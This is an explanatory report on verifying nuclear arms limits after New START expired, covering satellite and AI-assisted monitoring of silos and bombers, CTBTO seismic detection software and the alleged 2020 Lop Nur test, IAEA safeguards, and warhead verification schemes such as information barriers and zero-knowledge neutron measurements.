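When New START expired on 5 February 2026, its limits lapsed along with each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check them, according to CSIS's *A New Era*. That promise had also reassured each government that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems, so its loss could affect a leader's decision time. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite now stops working, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. The United States and Russia still notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

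In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but he let the deadline pass and then called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wants any agreement to include China. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller.

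Accounts of later events conflict. In October 2026 Trump said he was negotiating with Russia and China about reducing nuclear weapons, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*, but he gave no details. On 19 November he met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but contains nothing about limits, data exchanges or verification. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Trump did not rule out mutual inspections that day.

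The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) also reports that no negotiations are under way in any format, so Ryabkov's account seems more accurate than Trump's.

### Opening silos for satellites

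Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, published their plan three months before New START expired. They thought Russia was unlikely to readmit inspectors, since Putin had accused the United States of seeking Russia's defeat while trying "to get to our nuclear facilities". Their plan relies instead on remote monitoring that the monitored state actively helps, known as cooperative technical means.

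The two countries would first restore much of New START. They would promise to keep its limits, exchange data on the number, type and location of their weapons, announce when they built or destroyed any, and not interfere with each other's satellites. They could do this through a treaty or an informal arrangement, with a joint commission to settle disputes.

New silos would be hard to hide. Digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo, about 24 metres deep and 8 metres wide, leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth to get rid of. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images revealed hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

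Finding out whether an existing silo holds a missile would take more cooperation. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. The host could cover parts of the interior that the agreement did not concern. Submarine crews in port would open their missile tube hatches in the same way. Each side could ask for only a limited number of openings a year, and the host would probably need some flexibility over timing to avoid disrupting its operations.

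Commercial satellites may not be good enough to count missiles. The images that Morić and Korda used had a resolution of 30 centimetres, and in a picture of a submarine with open hatches they could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can take sharper pictures. In 2019 Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out from it that American spy satellites could achieve a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think that a satellite this sharp could probably tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good weather. The country being inspected could help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's covering a distinctive colour or putting radar reflectors in empty silos. It could also cheat by using an inflatable dummy or a cover to make a silo look loaded or empty.

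This weakens one attraction of the plan, which is that a government can publish commercial images of a suspected violation without revealing what its spy satellites can do. If only spy satellites can see whether a silo is loaded, the government might have to choose between proving its case and keeping their abilities secret. The gap between commercial and spy satellites is narrowing, however. Two companies sell software-enhanced images that they say are equivalent to 15-centimetre resolution, and a third has an American licence to sell 10-centimetre images.

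Between openings, satellites would watch for crews loading missiles. A Sandia National Laboratories report from 2000 estimated that loading an SS-18, a large Russian missile, took about 12 hours, and the job requires cranes and special vehicles that are visible from orbit. A satellite that passed every four hours would pass about three times during the loading. Night or cloud could hide the work from ordinary cameras but not from synthetic aperture radar. The host country might claim that the crew was only doing maintenance, but unusually frequent maintenance would raise suspicion.

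Mobile launchers would carry either a code that satellites could read or a simpler mark for their home base. Crews would leave them in the open at agreed times or when the other side asked. Mobile launchers survive by hiding, and the same images could help an attacker, so crews could remove or cover the simpler marks before going on patrol. The marks would not prove that the declared total was right, since an undeclared launcher could stay out of sight. Morić and Korda reply that New START's inspectors faced the same difficulty.

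### What AI would do with the images

People could examine images of a few open silos themselves. Software would be more useful for routinely monitoring air bases, storage sites and roads, where most images show nothing new.

One method compares radar images of the same place. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the phase of each echo, the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. The phase is very sensitive to the distance between the satellite and the ground. If nothing moves between two passes, the phases match closely. If a truck drives across a field, it disturbs the surface, and the phases no longer match along its tracks. This technique, called coherent change detection, revealed military vehicle tracks near a base at Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine.

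Morić and Korda propose using AI to flag such changes around warhead stores, where unexplained traffic might mean someone was moving weapons out. The host country could make traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which passing trucks would shift.

They also demonstrated AI on 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. The software detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters, and identified aircraft that had moved between satellite passes. Under an agreement, a similar program would count nuclear bombers in any weather. Once the clouds cleared, it would direct a sharper camera to read codes painted on the aircraft, and analysts would compare these with the declared list. The codes would also identify aircraft that look too similar for a classifier to tell apart. For example, a nuclear-capable B-52 differs from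 a conventional one by a fin on each side about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a good commercial image.

Morić and Korda give no error rates for the Dyagilevo software, so their example shows that the method can work at one base but not how often it would miscount. Suppose a base has 20 bombers and a classifier recognises each one 90% of the time. It would find all 20 on a single pass only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Repeated passes would solve this if the errors were independent, because the chance of missing the same parked bomber five times in a row would be 1 in 100,000.

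False alarms would also do less harm than they do in early warning, because analysts would have days instead of minutes to investigate one. If satellites took 6,000 images a day and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to check 60 false alerts a day. That is a lot of work, but nobody would have to decide about a launch in the meantime, so an operator could set a low threshold for alerts to miss fewer violations.

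Camouflage is a harder problem because it can cause the same error on every pass. If a net hides a declared bomber, the count will fall short of the list and the other side can ask where the aircraft is, but hiding an undeclared bomber causes no shortfall. An agreement could make the use of nets or other concealment a violation in itself, but someone would still have to detect it.

A classifier trained on one country's weapons might also do badly on another's, which would matter if China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan joined an informal arrangement, as Morić and Korda hope they eventually will. Silos should cause the least trouble because their design varies little between countries. This similarity has helped human analysts recognise them even in countries that had not built many before. Aircraft and mobile launchers vary more. States could supply training pictures of every type they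 declared, but a state might choose misleading ones, so the other side would need to test the classifier on images from its own satellites before relying on it.

### How many silos to open

Random checks can deter cheating without covering every silo. Suppose that a country has 400 silos and that 20 of them break the rules, for instance because they hold missiles although the country declared them empty. The other side picks 18 at random to open, the same number as New START's yearly inspections. The chance that it picks only silos that follow the rules is:

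(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (363/383) ≈ 0.39

The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore about 61%. If the cheating continued and the other side drew a new sample each year, the chance would rise to about 94% over three years.

| Silos breaking the rules (out of 400) | 18 opened | 43 opened | 100 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| 20 | 61% | 90% | over 99% |
| 40 | 86% | 99% | over 99% |

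Opening a door for a satellite should disrupt a base less than hosting a team of inspectors, so the two sides might agree to many more than 18 checks. Morić and Korda describe the figure of 18 as a political choice about how much checking was enough. But even 100 openings would leave about a 31% chance of missing four illegal missiles. Four missiles would hardly matter between countries that each had up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which supports their view that the main task is to detect a large build-up.

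These figures assume that the satellite always recognises a violation. If it recognised one only 70% of the time, the chance of catching a violation with 18 openings would fall from 61% to 48%. The figures also assume that the host cannot correct a violation before opening the door. Removing a missile probably takes about as long as loading one, so a few hours' notice would leave too little time. With several days' notice, the host could empty the silo between satellite passes, making the check much less effective.

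### Counting warheads

Counting a country's missiles does not show how many warheads they carry. To check the number of warheads, the inspecting side would choose a missile, and the host would uncover its front section and leave the re-entry vehicles in view of a satellite. Morić and Korda think the host would not need a shroud to protect secrets, because a sensor hundreds of kilometres away could not determine how the vehicles are built or what they are made of.

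For the same reason, the satellite could not distinguish warheads from decoys, because that would require measurements close to the object. Its count would therefore only be an upper limit on the number of warheads. This is a fairly small problem for a treaty that caps warheads, because a country gains little by having decoys count towards its limit. It would matter much more if a country had promised to dismantle particular warheads and could hand over decoys instead.

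A simpler option is to assign each missile a fixed number of warheads. New START did this with bombers, counting each as one warhead whatever it could carry. The 400 deployed American silo missiles carry one warhead each, but the Federation of American Scientists estimates that about half of them could carry three. If each missile counted as one warhead, the United States could therefore add 400 warheads, more than a quarter of the old limit, without changing its official total. Counting each missile at its maximum would prevent this, but it would overstate the current force, so the two sides would have to raise the limit or give up some missiles.

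The United States could increase its deployed warheads most quickly by loading more weapons onto bombers. Hundreds of weapons are already stored at bomber bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks. Morić and Korda accept that current satellites cannot watch these bases continuously and would probably miss the transfer of a few weapons. Their plan for stored weapons starts with some inspections on the ground, at sites that a country has declared free of nuclear weapons. They expect these visits to be easier to negotiate because inspectors would see no warheads, but the visits would still depend on trust built through remote monitoring.

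### SALT II and the case for inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on satellites to verify an earlier treaty, SALT II. Signed in 1979, it limited the number of missile launchers and bombers on each side. The US Senate never ratified it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed its provisions until 1986. They supplemented satellite images with other intelligence, and agreed not to conceal their forces in ways that would obstruct verification.

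Morić and Korda treat SALT II as a model, but Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, list it among early agreements with little or no verification. They note that it mainly capped the weapons that deliver warheads, while later treaties added limits on deployed warheads. SALT II is therefore a good precedent for counting launchers from space but a poor one for counting warheads. It also shows that an agreement can last for years without ratification if both governments find it useful.

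Many specialists doubt that remote monitoring is enough. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the United States could not confirm Russian compliance with a political agreement without on-site inspections, and that some experts see no point in extending the limits without verification. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, says that inspections helped American intelligence understand how Russia organises its forces, something a count of silos would not provide. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects estimates of Russian forces to become less precise without inspections. Military commanders would then probably ask for more weapons as a precaution.

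Elliott's warning is convincing, but it is also a reason to try the plan while inspections are unavailable, because even an imperfect look into 18 silos would make an estimate more precise. The plan could do harm if governments treated images that showed no violations as proof of compliance, particularly on warheads. They would need to keep using other intelligence and to state how much the images left uncertain.

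Politics may be a greater obstacle than image quality. Removing inspectors would meet one Russian objection, but Ryabkov has also demanded broad changes in American policy towards Russia. After the Shenzhen summit he repeated that nuclear risks cannot be separated from other factors affecting strategic stability, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. A government with those objections has little reason to open its silos on request. Rodgers and Horschig (2026) go further in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, arguing that agreements to cut arsenals are gone and unlikely to return.

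An informal arrangement would avoid a vote in the Senate, which CSIS thinks is very unlikely to approve any treaty with Russia while Putin remains in office. But it would also be easier to abandon. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that formal agreements create a shared understanding that cheating matters, which informal ones may lack. The promise not to interfere with satellites depends least on that understanding, because each country needs its own satellites for early warning and has reason to fear retaliation if it attacks the other's.

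## Machine learning in test-ban monitoring and nuclear safeguards

Two international bodies in Vienna collect far more monitoring data than their staff could examine without software. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks for signs of nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons.

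### From a signal to a reviewed list

The test-ban treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321.

| Technology | What it picks up | Certified at the end of 2025 | Planned |
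|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound under water | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |

Vibrations and sound can show where and when something exploded, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can be hard to interpret because civilian nuclear plants also release it, and a deep underground test may leak nothing.

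Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. Software flags a signal when ground shaking suddenly rises above its recent level. A second program uses the known speeds of seismic waves to find signals at different stations that could have come from the same event. It automatically produces lists of events about one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts correct the last list, add missed events and issue a reviewed version about two days later.

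The automatic lists contain many false events, in which the program has combined unrelated signals that happen to fit together. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) studied 587,407 events from ten years of one-hour lists. Analysts had rejected more than 58% of these events.

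### What NET-VISA changed

One cause of these errors is that the older matching program, Global Association, uses only the stations that recorded a signal. Suppose that three distant signals fit an explosion in Central Asia, but two closer stations, each with a 90% chance of detecting an explosion that size, recorded nothing. The chance that both would miss a real explosion is only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Global Association ignores this evidence, which an analyst would notice.

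NET-VISA, which researchers began developing in 2009, takes silent stations into account. It learns from analysts' past decisions how often each station detects events of a given size and distance, and how often it produces false signals. It then gives each possible event a score:

score = log (probability that the event happened and caused these signals ÷ probability that the signals are only noise)

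The program adjusts the event's place, time and size to improve the score, and discards events that score too low.

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, a 2017 paper on a possible successor to NET-VISA, reports that NET-VISA misses 60% fewer events than Global Association. Operating data from July 2018 to July 2019 show a similar improvement. Global Association's list contained about 70% of the events in the analysts' reviewed list, and NET-VISA's contained 86%, so the share of missed events fell from about 30% to 14%. False events fell much less, from 56% of the automatic list to 53%. Both false-event percentages are somewhat too high, because the reviewed list leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.

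The effect on the final list was smaller, because analysts were already finding many of the missed events themselves. Since January 2018 they have used NET-VISA to suggest extra events after they finish checking the older program's list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared periods of 1,200 days before and after the change. Analysts saved 4.6% more events afterwards, or about seven more a day. Earthquake activity also varies between periods, but the automatic list shrank slightly, which suggests that NET-VISA was responsible for the increase.

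In 2025 the member states' technical committee approved NET-VISA as the starting point for analysts, who will begin with its list instead of adding its suggestions at the end.

NET-VISA's score for an event also depends on how often earthquakes have occurred at its location, which could be a serious flaw because the system has to find explosions where earthquakes are rare. For North Korea's test of February 2013, the location lowered the score by 12.7 points, but the total was still 821.5. Across all the events NET-VISA found that year, the location penalty ranged from 4.4 to 23.8 points. A penalty of that size could matter for a very weak event that only a few stations recorded, which is what a state trying to hide a test would aim for.

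### Neural networks at the stations

NET-VISA can only combine signals that earlier software has detected, so researchers have tried using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to detect the signals. In *International Monitoring System 3-component seismic signal detection*, Heck, Garcia and Tibi (2023) trained a network called PhaseNet on 14 years of CTBTO recordings. This version found about as many real signals as versions trained on other seismic data, with a tenth as many false detections.

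The error rates were still high. When the researchers added more recordings of noise to the training data, the share of detections that were real rose from 15% to 40%, but the share of real signals that PhaseNet found fell from 60% to 50%. The test was demanding because it used two weeks in May 2010 for which analysts had searched unusually hard and found about 11,000 events, compared with 1,650 in the CTBTO's own list for the same days. Most of the extra events were presumably small, so PhaseNet might find much more than half of the signals that matter for the treaty.

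This work is still at the research stage. *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations* (Steinberg and Gaebler, September 2025) describes retraining PhaseNet and a similar network on a decade of CTBTO data to see whether they would work better than off-the-shelf versions.

### A weak signal from Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its main test site, on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he also said China had tried to hide the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China denies conducting a test.

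The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", but said that it could not determine their cause with confidence. The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and far above the level of these events. The two locations the CTBTO gave are almost 60 km apart, while Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the ratios of different seismic waves fitted an explosion. But he could not rule out a natural event, because the signal was weak and came from only one station.

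A common rule for explosions in hard rock shows how much decoupling could matter:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT)

By this rule, an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tonnes. If a chamber had weakened the signal 70-fold, close to the most that experiments have achieved, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The rule is unreliable for such small explosions, but with a range this wide, the magnitude alone cannot establish what happened.

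Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possibilities: the event was too small for the network, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. Better software would help most if the data centre missed it. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) explains that the data centre normally requires signals from at least three seismic stations before it accepts an event, so a signal from one station would not qualify however well a program detected it. Kitov searched for weaker events by comparing new recordings with those of earlier events nearby, which can find signals that ordinary detection misses. But this method needs an earlier event from the same area, and a decoupled explosion might not resemble past tests closely enough.

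In October 2025 the head of the CTBTO said that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). The 500-tonne figure is a better guide to what the network can identify. Even that figure may be too optimistic for a decoupled test, because a chamber could hide a larger explosion.

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test (*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Recordings of such experiments could help train classifiers, which otherwise have very few examples to learn from.

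Inspectors at Lop Nur might find more conclusive evidence, such as radioactive gas or a collapsed chamber. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. For now the CTBTO can only practise them. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

### Cameras, spent fuel and open sources

The IAEA has inspectors in most countries with nuclear plants and runs more than a thousand cameras in places such as reactor halls and fuel stores. The cameras take pictures at set intervals, and inspectors later check these for movements that the operator did not declare. Software routinely compares each picture with the one before and flags changes in the areas that matter, such as the path of a crane.

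Simple change detection also flags people walking past and lights being switched on. The agency and several national laboratories have been testing neural networks that recognise particular objects, such as the heavy casks that carry spent fuel. In a hypothetical case, a camera takes a picture every ten minutes for 90 days, or 12,960 in all, and the older software wrongly flags 2% of them. An inspector who spent 30 seconds on each false alert would need about two hours for that one camera. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.2% would cut this to about 13 minutes. The saving would be worthless if the classifier missed a cask, so trials need to measure missed casks as well as false alerts.

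Spent fuel gives off a faint blue glow in its storage pool. Inspectors routinely measure its brightness and compare it with the brightness expected from the operator's records of how long the fuel was in the reactor and how long it has cooled. If an assembly, or bundle of fuel rods, is dimmer than expected, rods may be missing. A newer instrument, which the International Atomic Energy Agency approved in 2017, measures gamma rays from many angles and computes a cross-section of the assembly that shows individual rods. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise missing rods, mostly on simulated assemblies because real ones with rods removed are rarely available. The networks still need to be shown to work on real fuel.

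The agency's analysts also search news reports, scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Software can translate and rank this material so that analysts read the most relevant items first. Like the software that helps prepare a president's briefing, it could rank an important document too low or distort one in a summary.

None of these methods works without access to nuclear sites. Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from some of the agency's cameras in February 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants. They could no longer verify Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, which the agency had estimated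 at about 440 kg. Satellites could photograph trucks and tunnel entrances but not the contents of a container. Software might suggest where to look, but inspectors would still have to measure the uranium.

### Findings that other governments will contest

The CTBTO gives its data and analysis to its member states and leaves them to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. The IAEA reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. In either body, an accused state and its allies can demand reasons and offer their own explanation.

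Dando's comment on Lop Nur gave a reason others could test, because seismologists in any member state can measure the same waves and argue about their ratios. If a neural network had rated the event 97% likely to be an explosion, China could have objected that the network had been trained on hardly any small explosions, and nobody could have shown convincingly what the 97% was based on. *An Explainable Phase-picking Model That Imitates Human Workflow* gives this lack of explanation as a reason such networks may be unsuitable for critical monitoring.

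Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using an explainable program. Their model scores an event on whether the stations that should have detected it did, whether the silent stations should have been silent, and whether the arrival times and signal strengths fit. An analyst can see which part of the score counts against an event. The researchers tested the model on a year of data and set each program to keep 95% of the real events.

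| Program | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Simple model (event size, depth and number of stations) | 30.2% |
| Explainable model | 59.2% |
| Best black-box model | 71.7% |

The test year had 61,658 events. If the usual 58% of them were false, analysts would have to review about 12 more false events a day with the explainable model than with the black-box one. That seems a modest amount of extra work in exchange for reasons that a government can examine. The larger problem is that either model would also reject 5% of the real events, or three to four a day, and a secret test could be among them. Using the scores to decide which events analysts check first would be safer than deleting any.

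Because a finding must be explained, a score alone is not enough to accuse a state. Black-box software can still be used to find signals, as long as an analyst can then confirm them from the recordings. The need for explanation also favours software that gives the same answer when someone repeats the analysis. In its early years of use, NET-VISA relearned its settings every week from the previous 60 days of analysts' work, so the same signals could have received a different score a month later. The version that member states approved in 2025 uses long-term settings, which should make its results easier to reproduce.

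Some clues are unsuitable for monitoring even if they are accurate and easy to explain. An event's location helps predict whether the event is real, but Cohen and colleagues kept their classifier from using it directly. A state that knew the software was more likely to dismiss events in certain regions could conduct a secret test in one of those regions.

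## Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A satellite image could not show which of a missile's re-entry vehicles were real warheads, even if a country uncovered them to be photographed, as Morić and Korda propose. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, an inspector would therefore want to measure each object before counting it as destroyed. The owner, or host, would resist, because the amount and arrangement of uranium and plutonium inside are among its most closely guarded secrets. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that many people read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding the host to disclose this information.

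*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead. The closest precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that neutron detectors could tell the missiles apart because the missiles carried different warheads. This worked on real weapons, but telling two known missiles apart is much easier than recognising a purpose-built fake.

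### Attributes, templates and information barriers

An attribute measurement checks for properties that a warhead should have, such as more than an agreed mass of plutonium. It needs no reference object and can cover several designs. However, the chosen limits can themselves be sensitive, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. A fake made of the right material might also meet all of them.

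A template measurement compares the object with a warhead known to be genuine. This method is harder to fool, but every result depends on the template being genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the template from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, since a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence would arm them with genuine warheads. Inspectors would need a separate template for each warhead design.

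Both kinds of measurement can collect secret information. The usual safeguard is an information barrier, equipment that measures the object and reveals only a yes or no answer. The host must be sure it leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged the answer. Neither can check this by looking inside, because modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to resolve.

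*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* proposes using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to examine. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, instead propose using modern software to avoid the limits of custom hardware. Software is easier to adapt to a new treaty, but it gives each side more places to hide something.

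### Comparing two objects without recording either

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without telling them anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end. A person who claims to know the password walks in by either branch, unseen. A checker, who never hears the password, then calls out which branch to come back by. Someone without the password would be on the wrong side of the door half the time, so their chance of passing 16 rounds by luck is 1 in 65,536.

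In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues applied this idea to warheads. Neutrons pass through the object and reach an array of bubble detectors, which contain tiny drops of liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics to hack. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the template's image:

preload = agreed total − bubbles expected behind the template

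Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles and a genuine warhead would produce 600 in one detector. The host preloads that detector with 400. A genuine warhead brings this and every other detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that produced 750 bubbles would bring the total to 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (its square root), so the fake would stand out.

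The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the candidate. If the host has tuned one set to the fake, putting that set behind the template makes both images come out wrong. The host would escape detection half the time in a single round, as in the tunnel, but only about once in 1,000 attempts over ten rounds.

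The image shows shape and density better than material. Turturica and Iancu (2023) argue in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* that the method cannot reliably identify isotopes, the different forms of one element. A fake warhead could therefore contain uranium-238, which is much more common, in place of weapons-grade uranium, which is mostly uranium-235.

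*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports measurements that rely on each isotope absorbing neutrons strongly at particular energies. A filter of secret composition alters the readings from the template and the candidate in the same way, so an inspector can compare them without working out what either contains. The inspector still receives numbers, however, so the guarantee of secrecy is weaker than with a blank image.

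Kowitt and colleagues have combined such a filter with an information barrier made of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The circuit counts neutrons only in two short windows after each pulse. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each window corresponds to a range of neutron energies. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window, while neither it nor uranium-238 does in the other. More uranium-235 therefore lowers the ratio of the count in the absorbing window to the count in the other.

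A thin plate of 92% enriched uranium stood in for both the template and a genuine warhead, and gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. A plate of depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, stood in for a fake and gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The gap is about six times its own uncertainty:

(0.482 − 0.372) ÷ √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

Chance would produce a gap this large about once in a billion tests. But the two plates were at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the result uses data only from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The experiment included no plutonium and no fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

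### What a trained classifier adds

A genuine warhead might fail a fixed comparison because it sits slightly off-centre or because something nearby scatters the radiation. An expert would notice this in the data, but an information barrier hides the data from the expert. A classifier can learn from examples to ignore such differences. *Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification* (Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker, 2023) studies networks that could check an X-ray image for particular components without anyone looking at it.

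Padilla, Komkov and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a classifier that never collects a full gamma-ray spectrum, which could reveal a warhead's materials. It separated notional warhead signatures from those of other nuclear, medical and industrial sources with 83% accuracy. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification* (Padilla, Siefert and colleagues) reports over 90% accuracy for a related project. If the first classifier erred equally often on genuine warheads, 17 in every 100 would fail the test, and each failure could start a diplomatic dispute.

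A classifier trained on real warheads may also keep traces of their design in its weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Someone who obtained the weights could feed in simulated designs to see which scored highest. MacGahan, Kupinski and colleagues (2016), in *Linear models to perform treaty verification tasks for enhanced information security*, reduced this risk by penalising a model during training for using information that the host had listed as secret. In simulations with plutonium objects, the model could still tell the objects apart. But the method protects only the secrets on the list, and the host may not think of everything that could help a rival.

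Turturica and Iancu tried to keep the measurements secret even during analysis. Their network scores how similar a candidate is to a template, using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on the encrypted readings without decrypting them. They trained it on simulated objects and tested it on 34 variations of a Soviet warhead model.

The encryption software could handle only a small network that examined one point on the object. This network was right every time on unencrypted data and 93.4% of the time on encrypted data, where it accepted no fakes but rejected 22.5% of the genuine warheads. The researchers think a false rejection would only lead to a more thorough check. The reported percentages imply that about 24 of the 34 variations were fakes. Even if those were a fair sample of possible fakes, a network that accepted 12% of fakes would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all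 24.

### The Chinese deep-learning scheme

Lyu and colleagues work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a centre of Chinese nuclear weapons research according to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025). They object to templates because a template might leak secrets, might not be genuine and can check only one design. Their neural network instead learns from simulations what a warhead looks like.

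In the simulated inspection, neutrons from a source split uranium-235 nuclei in the warhead, releasing faster neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled with plastic rods in a secret pattern. Behind the wall, an array of 1,024 bubble detectors records an image too scrambled to show the warhead's round shape. The network then classifies the object by whether it contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

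One simulated warhead had a core of 12 kg of uranium enriched to 96%. The fakes included a core enriched to 49% and one with 4 kg of uranium removed. Both produced clearly fewer neutrons. The Star describes millions of simulated components and extremely high accuracy, but the scientific paper gives neither the number of samples nor an error rate.

The network is also meant to accept loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shows that the result does not depend on the secret design. But it is a serious flaw for an inspector, since a state could hand over uranium from its stockpile and keep the warhead. The scheme would therefore be better suited to a treaty limiting weapons-grade uranium than to one limiting the number of warheads.

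Repeating the test would not solve this, because a box of uranium that passes the network's check once would probably pass it every time. The Star reports that several random rounds could reduce the odds of deception to nearly zero, but that is true in the tunnel, where a cheat has an even chance of failing each round.

The wall may also hide less than intended. The share of filled holes stays the same, so the total number of neutrons still depends on how much uranium-235 is present. An inspector who could read the detectors and had helped run the simulations might be able to estimate that amount.

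### Simulations, stand-ins and real weapons

No machine-learning method for confirming warheads appears to have a published test on a real one. The table shows what each result rests on.

| Method | What the test used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty neutron detectors | Real missiles | Told two missile types apart |
| Analog information barrier (Kowitt and colleagues) | Uranium plates | Told enriched from depleted uranium |
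| Neutron resonances with a secret filter (Engel and Danagoulian) | Stand-in objects | Showed that the comparison is feasible |
| Gamma-ray classifiers (Padilla and colleagues) | Notional warhead signatures | 83% and over 90% accurate |
| Encrypted network (Turturica and Iancu) | Simulation | 93.4% accurate |
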